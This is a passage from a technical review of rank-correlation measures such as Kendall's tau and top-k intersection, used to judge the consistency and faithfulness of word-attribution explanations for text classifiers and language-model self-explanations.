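Averaged scores also describe what the training procedure tends to learn, rather than how any one model works. In the example, "superb" and "excellent" would both get middling scores, although each model relies on only one of them. Someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier labelled a review positive needs that classifier's own scores, even if retraining would change them. The preprint makes the same distinction and suggests publishing those scores with a warning that they are unstable.

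### Partial orders

A more cautious approach is to leave pairs of features unranked when their order is uncertain, which gives a partial order. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, consider every model whose training error is below a chosen limit, and rank one feature above another only if all of these models agree.

They illustrate the idea with four features, of which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are correlated and play identical roles in the true formula. They trained five neural networks and explained the same prediction with SHAP. Four networks ranked *x*₂ above *x*₁, and one did the opposite. All five put *x*₃ third and *x*₄ last. Averaging the networks gives *x*₂ a score of 4.65 and *x*₁ a score of 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist. The network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error of the five. A partial order based on the five networks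 ranks *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, and *x*₃ above *x*₄, but leaves *x*₁ and *x*₂ unordered, so it orders five of the six pairs.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every order in their partial orders also holds in the rankings obtained by averaging scores or ranks over good models. Averaging can also order pairs on which good models disagree. In a partial order, a single good model with the opposite order leaves a pair unranked, so raising the error limit can only remove orders from the partial order. The method also has to consider every good model, which Laberge and colleagues can do for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for the neural networks that most text classifiers use. With neural networks, an analyst can only train a number of models and keep the orders they share, which may miss models that would disagree.

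A partial order can rank "brilliant" above "acting" while leaving "truly" unranked against either word. Tied scores cannot represent this, so tau-b does not apply. To compare two partial orders, an analyst can instead compute gamma from only the pairs ranked in both, and report what share of all pairs these are.

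## Averaging over classes to obtain one consistency score

Tau and top-k intersection each compare two rankings for one text and one class. A study usually covers many texts and several classes, and the consistency score reduces all these comparisons to one number. The analyst takes a text and a class, ranks the words under both explanations, and computes the measure. After doing this for every text, the analyst averages the values within each class, and then averages the class means:

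$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} m(A_{ic},B_{ic})$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, *N*꜀ is the number of texts explained for class *c*, *A*ᵢ꜀ and *B*ᵢ꜀ are the two rankings of text *i* for that class, and *m* is the measure. A single average over all values gives the same result if the analyst explains every class for every text, because each class then has the same number of values. The two averages can differ if the analyst explains only one class per text.

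Published studies often use a simpler average. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which compares attribution methods on text classifiers, reports the mean tau over all examples. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues follow the formula more closely. They classify medical abstracts into five disease categories, compute the Jaccard index of the top 20 tokens for each of ten pairs of methods, and average over the pairs. They then average over the categories with equal weight. The category means range from .17 for general pathological conditions to .33 for neoplasms (tumours), and the overall score is .27.

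However, each category mean comes from a single abstract, explained only for its predicted class, so the .17 could be due to that abstract and not to the category. The standard deviation of .09 describes the spread over pairs of methods, so it doesn't show how much the mean would differ for another abstract. Some of the values are impossible for two sets of 20 different words. A Jaccard index of .50, for example, would require 13.3 shared words. Some of the lists must have contained fewer different words, perhaps because repeated words counted once.

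### Which classes count

Suppose a news classifier has three classes, and the mean tau between two explanations is .9 for business, .9 for sport and -.6 for science. The unweighted average is .40. If 70% of the texts are about business, 20% about sport and 10% about science, the average weighted by class frequency is .75.

The weighted average describes the agreement a user would see on a typical text. The equal average is better for checking that explanations are reliable for every class, including rare ones. But the two explanations rank words in nearly opposite orders for science, which cannot be seen from either average, so the class means should be reported as well.

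If an analyst explains only the predicted class of each text and averages over all texts, the average weights each class by how often the classifier predicts it. A class that the classifier hardly ever predicts then has almost no influence. In the medical study, the classifier recognised only 6% of the general abstracts, although they make up a third of the full dataset. Weighting the five category means by each category's share of the dataset would lower the overall score only from .27 to .25, because the means are fairly close together.

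The equal average is less precise when some classes are rare. Suppose the news study has 1,000 texts and tau has a standard deviation of .3 within each class. The standard error is .009 for the weighted average and .013 for the equal one. The 100 science texts account for 61% of the equal average's variance.

Explaining every class for every text gives more data, but much of it may be of little interest. With six emotions, five of every six values concern an emotion that the classifier did not predict. If the analyst explains probabilities, such a class may have a probability close to 0 whichever words are present, so its word scores are all tiny and their order can be mostly noise. This noise lowers the average even if the two explanations agree well on the predicted class.

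### Two classes can count as one

With two classes and probabilities as outputs, averaging over classes may add nothing. SHAP and integrated gradients then give each word opposite scores for the two classes, as noted earlier, because they are linear. This means that their scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their scores for each, and that every word has a score of 0 when the output is constant. The two probabilities add up to the constant 1, which gives

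$$\phi_i^{\text{neg}}=0-\phi_i^{\text{pos}}=-\phi_i^{\text{pos}}$$

so changing the class reverses both signed rankings. A pair of words that was concordant stays concordant, because both rankings now put it in the opposite order. In the running example, the signed tau is .93 for "positive" and .93 for "negative", and so is the average. The absolute tau is also the same for both classes, at .71.

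LIME behaves the same way if it uses the same random copies of the text for both classes. If it draws new copies for each class, the two taus can differ, but only because of sampling noise. A method that discards negative scores isn't linear, so its ranking for "negative" may contain information that its ranking for "positive" does not.

Signed top-k intersection can differ between the two classes because reversing a ranking brings different words to the top. For "positive", the top two words are "brilliant" and "rescued" in scores A and "brilliant" and "truly" in scores B, so the value is .50. For "negative", the top two words are "dull" and "script" in both, so the value is 1. The average is .75, but the separate values are more informative because they show that A and B agree better on the evidence against a positive review than on the evidence for one.

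Even the value of 1 should be interpreted with care. In scores B, "script" scores -.01 for "negative", so it counts slightly against the class. It is in the top two only because B has just one word, "dull", that supports "negative". For a signed top *k*, *k* should be no larger than the number of words that support the class in either list.

With three or more classes, a linear method's scores for each word still add up to 0 over all classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. The analyst can work out the last class's scores from the others, but the taus can all differ, so averaging them is no longer redundant. Averaging is also not redundant for classifiers that can assign several labels to one text, since they give each label its own probability.

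### Adding the same function to every logit

An analyst can avoid the link between the classes by explaining logits, but the rankings may then depend on something that has no effect on the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function *g* of the input to every logit:

$$\tilde f_c(x)=f_c(x)+g(x)$$

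The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all logits. Adding *g* to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by *e*^{*g*(*x*)}, which cancels out, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) argues that much of this also applies to methods that use finite differences instead of gradients.

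To see the effect on tau, suppose that scores A explain the logit *f* for "positive", and that the logit for "negative" is always -*f*. Adding -2*f* to both logits changes them to -*f* and -3*f*. The difference between them is still 2*f*, so the classifier gives every text the same probabilities as before.

For "positive", a linear method now gives the words scores of -A instead of A, so "dull" moves from last place to first. For "negative", the scores change from -A to -3A, which leaves the words in the same order. The signed tau between the original and new classifiers is therefore -1 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". These average to a consistency score of 0, even though the two classifiers make identical predictions.

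A different choice of *g* changes the rankings for both classes. If *g* adds 1 to each logit whenever the text contains "by", then "by" ranks first for both "positive" and "negative", whether words are sorted by signed or absolute attribution.

A shared function can also make two attribution methods agree. Suppose *g* adds a different fixed amount for each word, and the gaps between these amounts are larger than any differences in the original scores. SHAP and a method that leaves out one word at a time would both add each word's fixed amount to its original score, so both would rank the words by these amounts. Tau would be 1 for every class, even if the methods disagreed completely about the part of the logits that determines the prediction.

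The logit gradients of ordinary classifiers, to which nobody has added a function to mislead an analyst, often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also reflect how typical an input is of each class. In their experiments with image classifiers, strengthening this connection made the gradients better explanations, and weakening it made them worse. The part of the logits shared by all classes may therefore not be arbitrary in practice, but it can still differ between two trainings of a model because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

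Explaining probabilities instead of logits removes the problem, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows for gradients. If changing an input raises all logits at the same rate, the gradients of the probabilities are 0. An analyst who prefers logits can subtract each word's average score over all classes from its score for each class. With a linear method, this removes the contribution of *g*. With two classes, it also makes the scores exact opposites again, so the analyst needs to compare only one class.

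### Making one keyword list per class first

An analyst can combine the scores for each class into one list and compare the lists, instead of comparing rankings text by text. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, make such lists for eight types of web text, such as news-like narratives, how-to guides and song lyrics. To rank the keywords for a class, they take the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified text and average each word's scores over the texts.

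Comparing lists can give the opposite result to comparing texts. In the table, two methods score the words "brilliant" and "acting" in two reviews.

| | Method 1: brilliant | Method 1: acting | Method 2: brilliant | Method 2: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | .60 | .20 | .20 | .40 |
| Review 2 | .20 | .40 | .60 | .20 |
| Average | .40 | .30 | .40 | .30 |

The two methods rank the words in opposite orders in both reviews, so the average tau is -1. But each word's average attribution across the reviews is the same for both methods, so their keyword lists have a tau of 1.

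The reverse is also possible. If method 2 instead gave "brilliant" and "acting" scores of .30 and .20 in the first review and .10 and .60 in the second, it would order the words as method 1 does in both reviews, and the average tau would be 1. Its average scores would be .20 for "brilliant" and .40 for "acting", so tau between the two methods' averaged scores would be -1. Averaging the scores first lets large scores in a few texts determine the order, whereas computing tau for each text first gives each text the same weight.

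Rare words are also a problem for keyword lists. When Rönnqvist and colleagues combined their 100 training runs, the ten words with the highest average scores for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". Nine of the ten were selected in only one run, and the other in three. "Abstract", which was selected in 98 runs, ranked 45th.

They therefore kept only words selected in more than 70% of runs. To find 100 such words for a class, they had to go down to rank 22,940 of the unfiltered list on average. For spoken texts, on which the classifier performed worst, no word passed the 70% threshold. A consistency score based on these lists would be undefined for this class, and the analyst would have to leave the class out of the average or count it as 0.

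An advantage of keyword lists is that chance hardly affects their top-k intersection. Two random sets of 100 words from a list of 22,940 would have an average overlap of only .004. The lists show which words a classifier associates with a class in general, but they can't show whether a person reading the explanation of a particular text would see the same words from both methods.

### A method that ignores the class can look consistent

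A high consistency score doesn't show that an explanation has anything to do with the class. Suppose a method ranks words by length. Its rankings are the same for every class and after every retraining of the model, so it gets a perfect score of 1 in a comparison between trainings.

One way to detect such a method is to compare its rankings of the same text for two different classes. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, use the average

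$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau\big(P_i^{c},P_i^{\hat c}\big)$$

where *P*ᵢᶜ is the ranking of text *i* for class *c*, and *ĉ* is another class. Here a low tau is desirable. Following the code of an earlier attribution method, AttCAT, they use the next class in the classifier's numbering as *ĉ*. With two classes, this is simply the other class.

Contrast-CAT, their own method, compares the network's internal values for a text with those for reference texts to which the network gives a near-zero probability of belonging to the class. They tested it and eleven other methods on a BERT language model and four datasets of positive and negative reviews. The last column of the table gives their main measure of faithfulness for the Amazon reviews, which is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when they delete different numbers of the highest-ranked tokens.

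| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB | Fall in probability, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .424 |
| Attention rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .327 |
| Partial LRP | .952 | .924 | .957 | .859 | .463 |
| Full LRP | .732 | .629 | .712 | .533 | .242 |
| Grad-SAM | .158 | .138 | .282 | .084 | .312 |
| TransAtt | .153 | .135 | .342 | .061 | .461 |
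| Attention gradients | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .061 |
| Attention × gradients | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .054 |
| CAT | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .482 |
| AttCAT | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .527 |
| TIS | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .560 |
| Contrast-CAT | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | <.05 | .703 |

Raw attention uses the attention weights of the last layer, and attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. The network computes these weights once for each text, whichever class the analyst wants to explain, so the word rankings for any two classes are identical and their tau is 1. Han and colleagues also found values of 1.00 or .999 for both methods with four other language models. If an analyst compares the attention weights of two trainings, tau is the same for every class, so averaging over classes doesn't change it.

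A low tau between classes doesn't mean that a method is faithful. Attention gradients pass the test, but deleting their highest-ranked tokens lowers the probability by only .061, compared with .424 for raw attention, which fails. A method that assigned random scores for each class would also pass, with an average tau of about 0.

With two classes, a linear method applied to probabilities reverses its signed ranking when the class changes, as shown above, so the tau between classes should ideally be -1 rather than the 0 expected of unrelated rankings. The table combines all values below .05, so it can't distinguish reversed rankings from unrelated ones.

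The formula also defines *P*ᵢᶜ as a list of token positions sorted by score. If these lists were passed directly to a tau function, the results contain the index error described earlier. Identical rankings still give 1, so the result for attention holds. But the position lists for scores A and their exact reverse give -.29 instead of -1, and those for a random order of 20 tokens and its reverse give -.05 on average. A method that completely reverses its ranking could therefore look as if its two rankings were unrelated, and the values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret.

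The test works only in signed order. In absolute order, a linear method gives the same ranking for both classes of a two-class problem, so it would fail with a tau of 1 even though its signs show which class each word supports. With more than two classes, the result also depends on which other class the analyst chooses. AG News has four topics, so the next class in the numbering is one of three possible comparisons. It would be better to average over all three or to use the class with the second-highest probability.

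*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) uses a similar test for images. It defines class sensitivity as 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation between the explanations for the predicted class and an alternative class. Identical explanations score .5, uncorrelated ones 1 and reversed ones 1.5. Reporting either measure next to the consistency score makes it easier to spot a method that is consistent because it ignores the class.

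### Short texts and missing values

The formula weights all texts within a class equally, but tau varies much more by chance in short texts than in long ones. With two words, it can only be 1 or -1. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) excluded texts of two words or fewer, partly because such texts can have very large differences in rank correlation.

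Weighting texts by their number of word pairs would give long texts too much influence. A 100-word text would count 177 times as much as an 8-word phrase. It is simpler to set a minimum length, give each text the same weight, and report results for short and long texts separately.

The sentence length bias of top-k intersection can also distort comparisons between classes, such as when science articles are longer than sport reports. *More Than Words* (2021) avoids much of this problem by comparing the top *K* percent of tokens, and Sinha and colleagues compare the top 50%.

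Tau is undefined for some texts. A one-word text has no pairs, and if every word in one list has the same score, the denominator of tau-b is 0. This can happen when LIME gives every word a score of zero. Suppose three texts have a tau of .8 and two have none. The average is .80 if the analyst leaves out the two texts and .48 if the analyst treats their taus as 0. Leaving them out is usually more sensible, because an undefined tau isn't evidence that two rankings are unrelated. But some averaging functions skip missing values without a warning, so the analyst should report the number of undefined taus for each class.

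### Negative values

Sinha and colleagues use Spearman's rho to compare the explanations of original and reworded texts, and replace negative values with 0 before averaging. They argue that a negative correlation makes no sense when comparing only differences in rank, and that it can spuriously lower the average.

A negative correlation shows that two explanations tend to put words in opposite orders, and clipping it to 0 discards this information. Clipping also biases the average upward. Taus of .3 and -.3 average 0, but after clipping they average .15. For the three news classes, clipping the class means raises the equally weighted average from .40 to .60, because the -.6 for science counts as 0.

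Clipping negative tau values to 0 makes unrelated rankings look similar. Their average tau is normally 0, but clipping the value for each text raises it to about .12 for 8-word texts and .06 for 20-word texts. Because the bias is larger for short texts, it can create a false difference between two datasets. If the scale must not include negative numbers, (1 + τ)/2 is a better choice because it keeps all the information.

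A median can also hide negative values. *More Than Words* takes the median overlap between repeated runs of an attribution method on the same text. A median is less sensitive to a single unusual run, but the median of the three class means is .9, which does not show the problem with the science class.

### How certain is the score?

A consistency score computed from 100 texts would differ slightly for another 100. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the original texts with replacement, so some texts appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The analyst computes the complete consistency score for each of, say, 2,000 samples and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports 95% bootstrap intervals for two measures of faithfulness,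 and the same procedure works for tau or top-k intersection.

The analyst should draw whole texts, not separate pairs of a text and a class, because the values for different classes of one text are related. With two classes, for example, the taus for "positive" and "negative" are identical. If tau has a standard deviation of .3 over 100 texts, the interval is about ±.06. Treating the taus for both classes as 200 independent values would narrow it to about ±.04 without adding any information.

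If each text has a value for only one class, drawing the texts separately within each class is better because a rare class could otherwise be missing from some samples. The method cannot help when each class has only one text, as in the medical study, because every sample would then be the same.

To test whether one pair of methods agrees better than another, the analyst should use the same sampled texts for both pairs and compute the difference each time. Some texts are hard for every method to explain, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. An interval for their difference accounts for this, whereas two separate intervals may overlap even when the difference is clear.

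A bootstrap over texts captures only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. It doesn't show how much the score would change if the analyst retrained the model or reran a random method like LIME. To include that variation, the analyst also has to repeat the training or the explanations.

### Keeping tau and top-k intersection separate

Tau and top-k intersection have different ranges and different chance levels, so they are better kept as separate scores after each is averaged over texts and classes.

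Correcting for chance would bring the scales closer together, but the average would still hide disagreement between the measures. In the two 100-word cases described earlier, the averages of tau and top-5 intersection would be almost the same, even though the measures disagree in opposite directions. The average would be .55 when the rankings share only their top five words (tau .10, intersection 1) and .50 when the top five swap places with the next five (tau .99, intersection 0).

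## Agreement between methods and what it says about correctness

Researchers have also used tau between two attribution methods to decide whether one of them is any good. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Method X explains the model's predictions well.
2. Any two methods that explain a prediction well rank its words in nearly the same order.
3. Method Y's rankings correlate only weakly with X's.
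4. Therefore, method Y does not explain the predictions well.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call this reasoning "agreement as evaluation". Measuring tau can establish only the third premise.

### Attention weights and gradients

The argument goes back to Jain and Wallace, who asked whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions. If they do, the weights should correlate with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so its internal state at each word also depends on the surrounding words. They compared it with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The table gives the mean tau between attention and the other scores, as a range where the two classes differ.

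| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
| Full film reviews | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| World or business news | .35–.42 | .32–.35 | .75–.77 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | .42–.43 | .42–.44 | .81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | .20 | .16 | .48 |

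Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's tau is low because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words. Its attention weight for "waste" applies to an internal state that also holds information about neighbouring words, whereas the gradient is computed for "waste" itself. If they are right, the low tau shows only that an attention weight is not a score for a single word, not that attention explains nothing.

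"Attention is not Explanation" says that gradients are not ground truth, that how high tau should be is subjective, and that unimportant words may lower it. But noise from unimportant words should affect every comparison, and gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than .2 on average. This difference is a stronger argument against attention than the low taus alone because it doesn't require a fixed standard for a good tau. However, gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in one word, so they would probably agree with each other better than with attention even if attention were faithful.

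In a second experiment, which did not rely on agreement, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights directly and observed the output. For one negative film review, shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only .006. They also found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to their paper, points out that this experiment detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them.

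The two experiments can also lead to different conclusions. In the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably for positive cases, where a few words are decisive. But tau between attention and gradients was lower for these cases (.38) than for negative ones (.47). The notes average 1,858 tokens, so a few decisive words have almost no effect on tau.

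### Trusted methods that disagree

Neely and colleagues tested whether more recent attribution methods agree with one another. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations for a text with those for a baseline. Grad-SHAP approximates SHAP using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP uses DeepLIFT. The researchers trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT three times each on five datasets and explained their predictions for 500 texts per dataset. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT, which is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

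The table shows the mean tau between these methods and between each method and attention. Like the averages Neely and colleagues report, it leaves out the two pairs in which one method is based on the other.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: between methods | BiLSTM: with attention | DistilBERT: between methods | DistilBERT: with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (full film reviews) | .66 | .22 | .11 | .19 |
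| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | .66 | .13 | .10 | .10 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | .36 | .24 | .18 | .22 |
| SNLI (same task) | .22 | .27 | .10 | .17 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | .23 | .05 | .06 | .14 |
| Average | .43 | .18 | .11 | .17 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, the results resemble those of Jain and Wallace, since attention is the outlier among methods that otherwise agree. With DistilBERT, the other methods agree slightly better with attention than with each other, so if a low tau were a reason to reject attention, it would be a stronger reason to reject them.

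Neely and colleagues instead reject the argument. They conclude that rank correlation is not an objective test unless the true ranking is known, as it can be when researchers construct the data themselves. Their follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, gives further reasons, including an SST-2 sentence in which almost all methods highlight "technically", yet the average tau is .01. Tau over full rankings fails to show this agreement, but a comparison of the top words would have shown it.

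The other, more fundamental reason is that, contrary to the second premise, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which of them matters more, and two methods can order them differently without either being wrong.

### What a low tau rules out

Suppose that a true ranking *T* does exist. If Y and *T* order a pair of words differently, then X must disagree with one of them about that pair. Counting such pairs gives limits on Y's tau with the true ranking. Without ties,

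$$\tau_{XY}+\tau_{XT}-1\;\le\;\tau_{YT}\;\le\;1-|\tau_{XY}-\tau_{XT}|$$

and the same limits hold for averages over texts. Take the tau of .37 between attention and gradients on full film reviews. If gradients had a tau of .90 with the true ranking, attention's would have to be between .27 and .47, and the argument would succeed. If gradients had a tau of only .37 with the true ranking, attention's could be anywhere from -.26 to 1. The conclusion therefore depends on how good X is, which the comparison doesn't measure.

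The limits also show that two methods with a low tau can't both be close to the same true ranking. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their tau for DistilBERT on SST-2 is .04. Their taus with the exact Shapley ranking therefore add up to at most 1.04, so at least one is .52 or less. If both methods use the same baseline, at least one approximation has a real error. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two methods are not interchangeable.

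Most pairs of methods estimate different quantities, so both can be correct even when their rankings disagree. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to a review's score if the review contains "superb" or "excellent" or both, and 0.1 if it contains "acting". For a review with all three words, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for "superb", 0 for "excellent" and 0.1 for "acting", because removing one adjective leaves the other, which is enough to add the 1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The tau-b between these rankings is -1, although both sets of scores are correct.

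Even two versions of one method can measure different things. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a result about how to treat the other features when scoring one of them. An analyst can choose their values independently of the scored feature, or choose values that usually occur with it. The second option can give credit to a word the model ignores if that word tends to appear with one the model uses.

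### Agreement from shared flaws

High agreement between two methods does not prove that either is correct. If methods X and Y have a tau of .90 with each other, but X has a tau of 0 with the true ranking, then Y's tau with the true ranking must be between -.10 and .10.

Methods can agree because they work in similar ways. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP have a tau of .97 for the BiLSTM on SST-2 and .50 for DistilBERT, where the unrelated methods average .10. This is why Neely and colleagues left such pairs out. They also cite earlier work in which LIME and SHAP both tended to rank a word with no effect as the most important, so two methods can agree and both be wrong.

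Agreement among many methods doesn't establish that a ranking is correct, because the result depends on which methods the analyst includes. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, four of them gradient-based, on a recurrent network that sorts news texts by topic. The gradient methods' rankings correlated highly with each other. Spearman's rho was about .4 to .6 between LIME and the other methods, but only .2 to .4 between KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, and the others. A majority vote among the six would favour the gradient methods partly because there are more of them.

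The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Rank agreement, which counts only shared words with the same rank, was below .1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but the ranks of many of those features may differ by only one or two places.

*ICE* (2026), a paper on testing explanations by changing the input, shows how attribution methods could share a flaw on text. In 18 of 56 English configurations that tested attributions by deleting words, the attributions had a win rate below 50%, which the paper calls anti-faithful. Most of these 18 configurations used gradient methods, which often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of a sentence and ignored the words relevant to the task. Two gradient methods that do this would agree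 on the top word and mislead the reader in the same way.

### Disagreement as a warning

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. The study used tabular data with seven features, so the figure may differ for text, which has many more features.

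Comparing methods can still be useful. Suppose an analyst wants to tell a user that a review was classified as negative because of "waste". If a second method ranks "waste" near the bottom, the analyst should investigate before making the claim. Neely and colleagues accept that agreement can be informative, for example about how a method's theoretical properties work out in practice.

The average tau for DistilBERT is .11, so any fixed threshold that looks reasonable would flag most texts, which makes the warning less useful. An analyst can more sensibly compare a text's tau with the usual value for the same model, pair of methods and text length, and examine the texts that fall well below it. For a highlighted explanation, the analyst should make the same comparison with top-k intersection instead of tau.

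### What evidence of faithfulness adds

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model instead of with another explanation. In the running example, scores A rank "rescued" above "dull", and scores B do the opposite. An analyst can delete each word separately and run the classifier again. If deleting "dull" changes the output by .30 and deleting "rescued" changes it by .15, B's ranking of the two words matches the effects of deleting them, and A's does not. The tau of .71 between A and B could not have shown this, because it measures only how well the two rankings agree with each other.

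*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a given set of changes to the input, within a stated margin, and if the model has learned to handle inputs changed in this way. Deleting words often violates the second condition, since a classifier trained on complete sentences may respond strangely to one with a gap. A deletion test then partly measures this strange response.

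The choice of test also affects which method does better. In the example with "superb", "excellent" and "acting", deleting the highest-ranked word lowers the score by .1 for leave-one-out and by 0 for the Shapley values, so leave-one-out does better. Deleting the two highest-ranked words lowers it by .1 for leave-one-out and by 1 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values do better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three existing criteria and also finds that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

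A faithfulness score therefore also depends on the assumption that the chosen changes to the input are the ones that matter. But that is easier to justify than assuming that method X is right. For example, an analyst who wants to know which words could be removed without changing the model's decision can test that directly by removing words.

Asking people which explanation looks right cannot replace a test of faithfulness. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* recommends combining checks against human intuition with other measures. For three language models on an inference task, *ICE* found no correlation between how well attributions matched human judgments and how faithful they were (all coefficients were between -.04 and .04).

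### Attributions for an answer and for its explanation

Researchers now also use rank correlation to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from four datasets and had them write five explanations for each answer. They then used LIME or a version of integrated gradients to score the words of the question twice, once for their effect on the answer and once for their effect on the explanation. They call an explanation self-consistent if the same words matter for both.

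In one example, where the correct answer is "windy", the explanation that wind fills sails has the highest Spearman's rho (.25), and the one focused on calm seas has the lowest (.08). Across the ECQA dataset of commonsense questions, with the larger model and LIME, the average rho was .05 for the worst explanation and .32 for the best. Cosine similarity hardly varied, from .077 to .087. Admoni and colleagues conclude that rho separates good explanations from bad ones more reliably than cosine similarity does.

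The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because "best" and "worst" appear to mean the highest and lowest values of the measure itself, and any measure that varies by chance will show a gap between them. The highest of five random values from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a gap of .27 corresponds to a standard deviation of about .11. For unrelated rankings of 50 words, rho has a standard deviation of .14, so chance could produce a gap this large. A wider gap is therefore not in itself evidence of a better measure.

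A training experiment by Admoni and colleagues gives better support. They trained the larger model to prefer explanations with a high rho over those with a low one. On ECQA, its mean rho rose from .18 to .21. Its mean cosine similarity also rose, from .081 to .097, although the training did not use it, so rho must measure something other than noise. Accuracy hardly changed. Before training, rho was about the same for correct answers (.186) as for incorrect ones (.182), so a self-consistent explanation does not indicate that the answer is right.

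But the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. They also compared how LIME and integrated gradients rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their overlap for the top three was about .6. Both values are what would be expected by chance with five explanations, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. An explanation that is self-consistent under LIME is apparently no more likely than any other to be self-consistent under integrated gradients.

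Self-consistency also doesn't test whether an explanation is true. The answer and the explanation could both depend heavily on the word "sails", giving a high rho, even if the explanation is that "sails" played no part in the answer.

### Models that score their own inputs

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models to produce attribution scores directly. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B made these decisions on ten datasets and scored the input separately by field (such as the camera's model name) and by word.

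Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores within each field, ranked the fields by these averages, and computed tau between this ranking and the one from the field scores. The average tau was often close to 0. Many datasets have only a few fields, which makes tau very noisy for a single pair of records, but each average covers between 91 and 2,293 pairs, so the small number of fields doesn't fully explain the low values.

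However, averaging may be part of the cause. If one word in a five-word model name scores .80 and the others score 0, the field's average is .16, so it ranks below a one-word field that scores .30. Summing the scores would rank the model name first. A model could therefore give sensible scores at both levels and still have a low tau.

The faithfulness results support this caution. The researchers removed growing shares of the highest-scoring features and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance, so lower values are better. Self-explanations scored between .13 and .32. CERTA, which replaces parts of a record with values from other records and counts how often each replacement was needed to flip the decision, scored below .10. But CERTA's own tau between fields and words averaged only .15, .21 and .35 for the three models. Low agreement between the two levels does not therefore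 mean that the explanations are unfaithful. (The test may favour CERTA somewhat, because both work by changing the input.)

Agreement between prompts was a better guide to correctness. Teofili and colleagues requested each explanation with three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. Tau between the resulting field rankings was often between 0 and .5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about .6 for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 also gave the most faithful attribution scores, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

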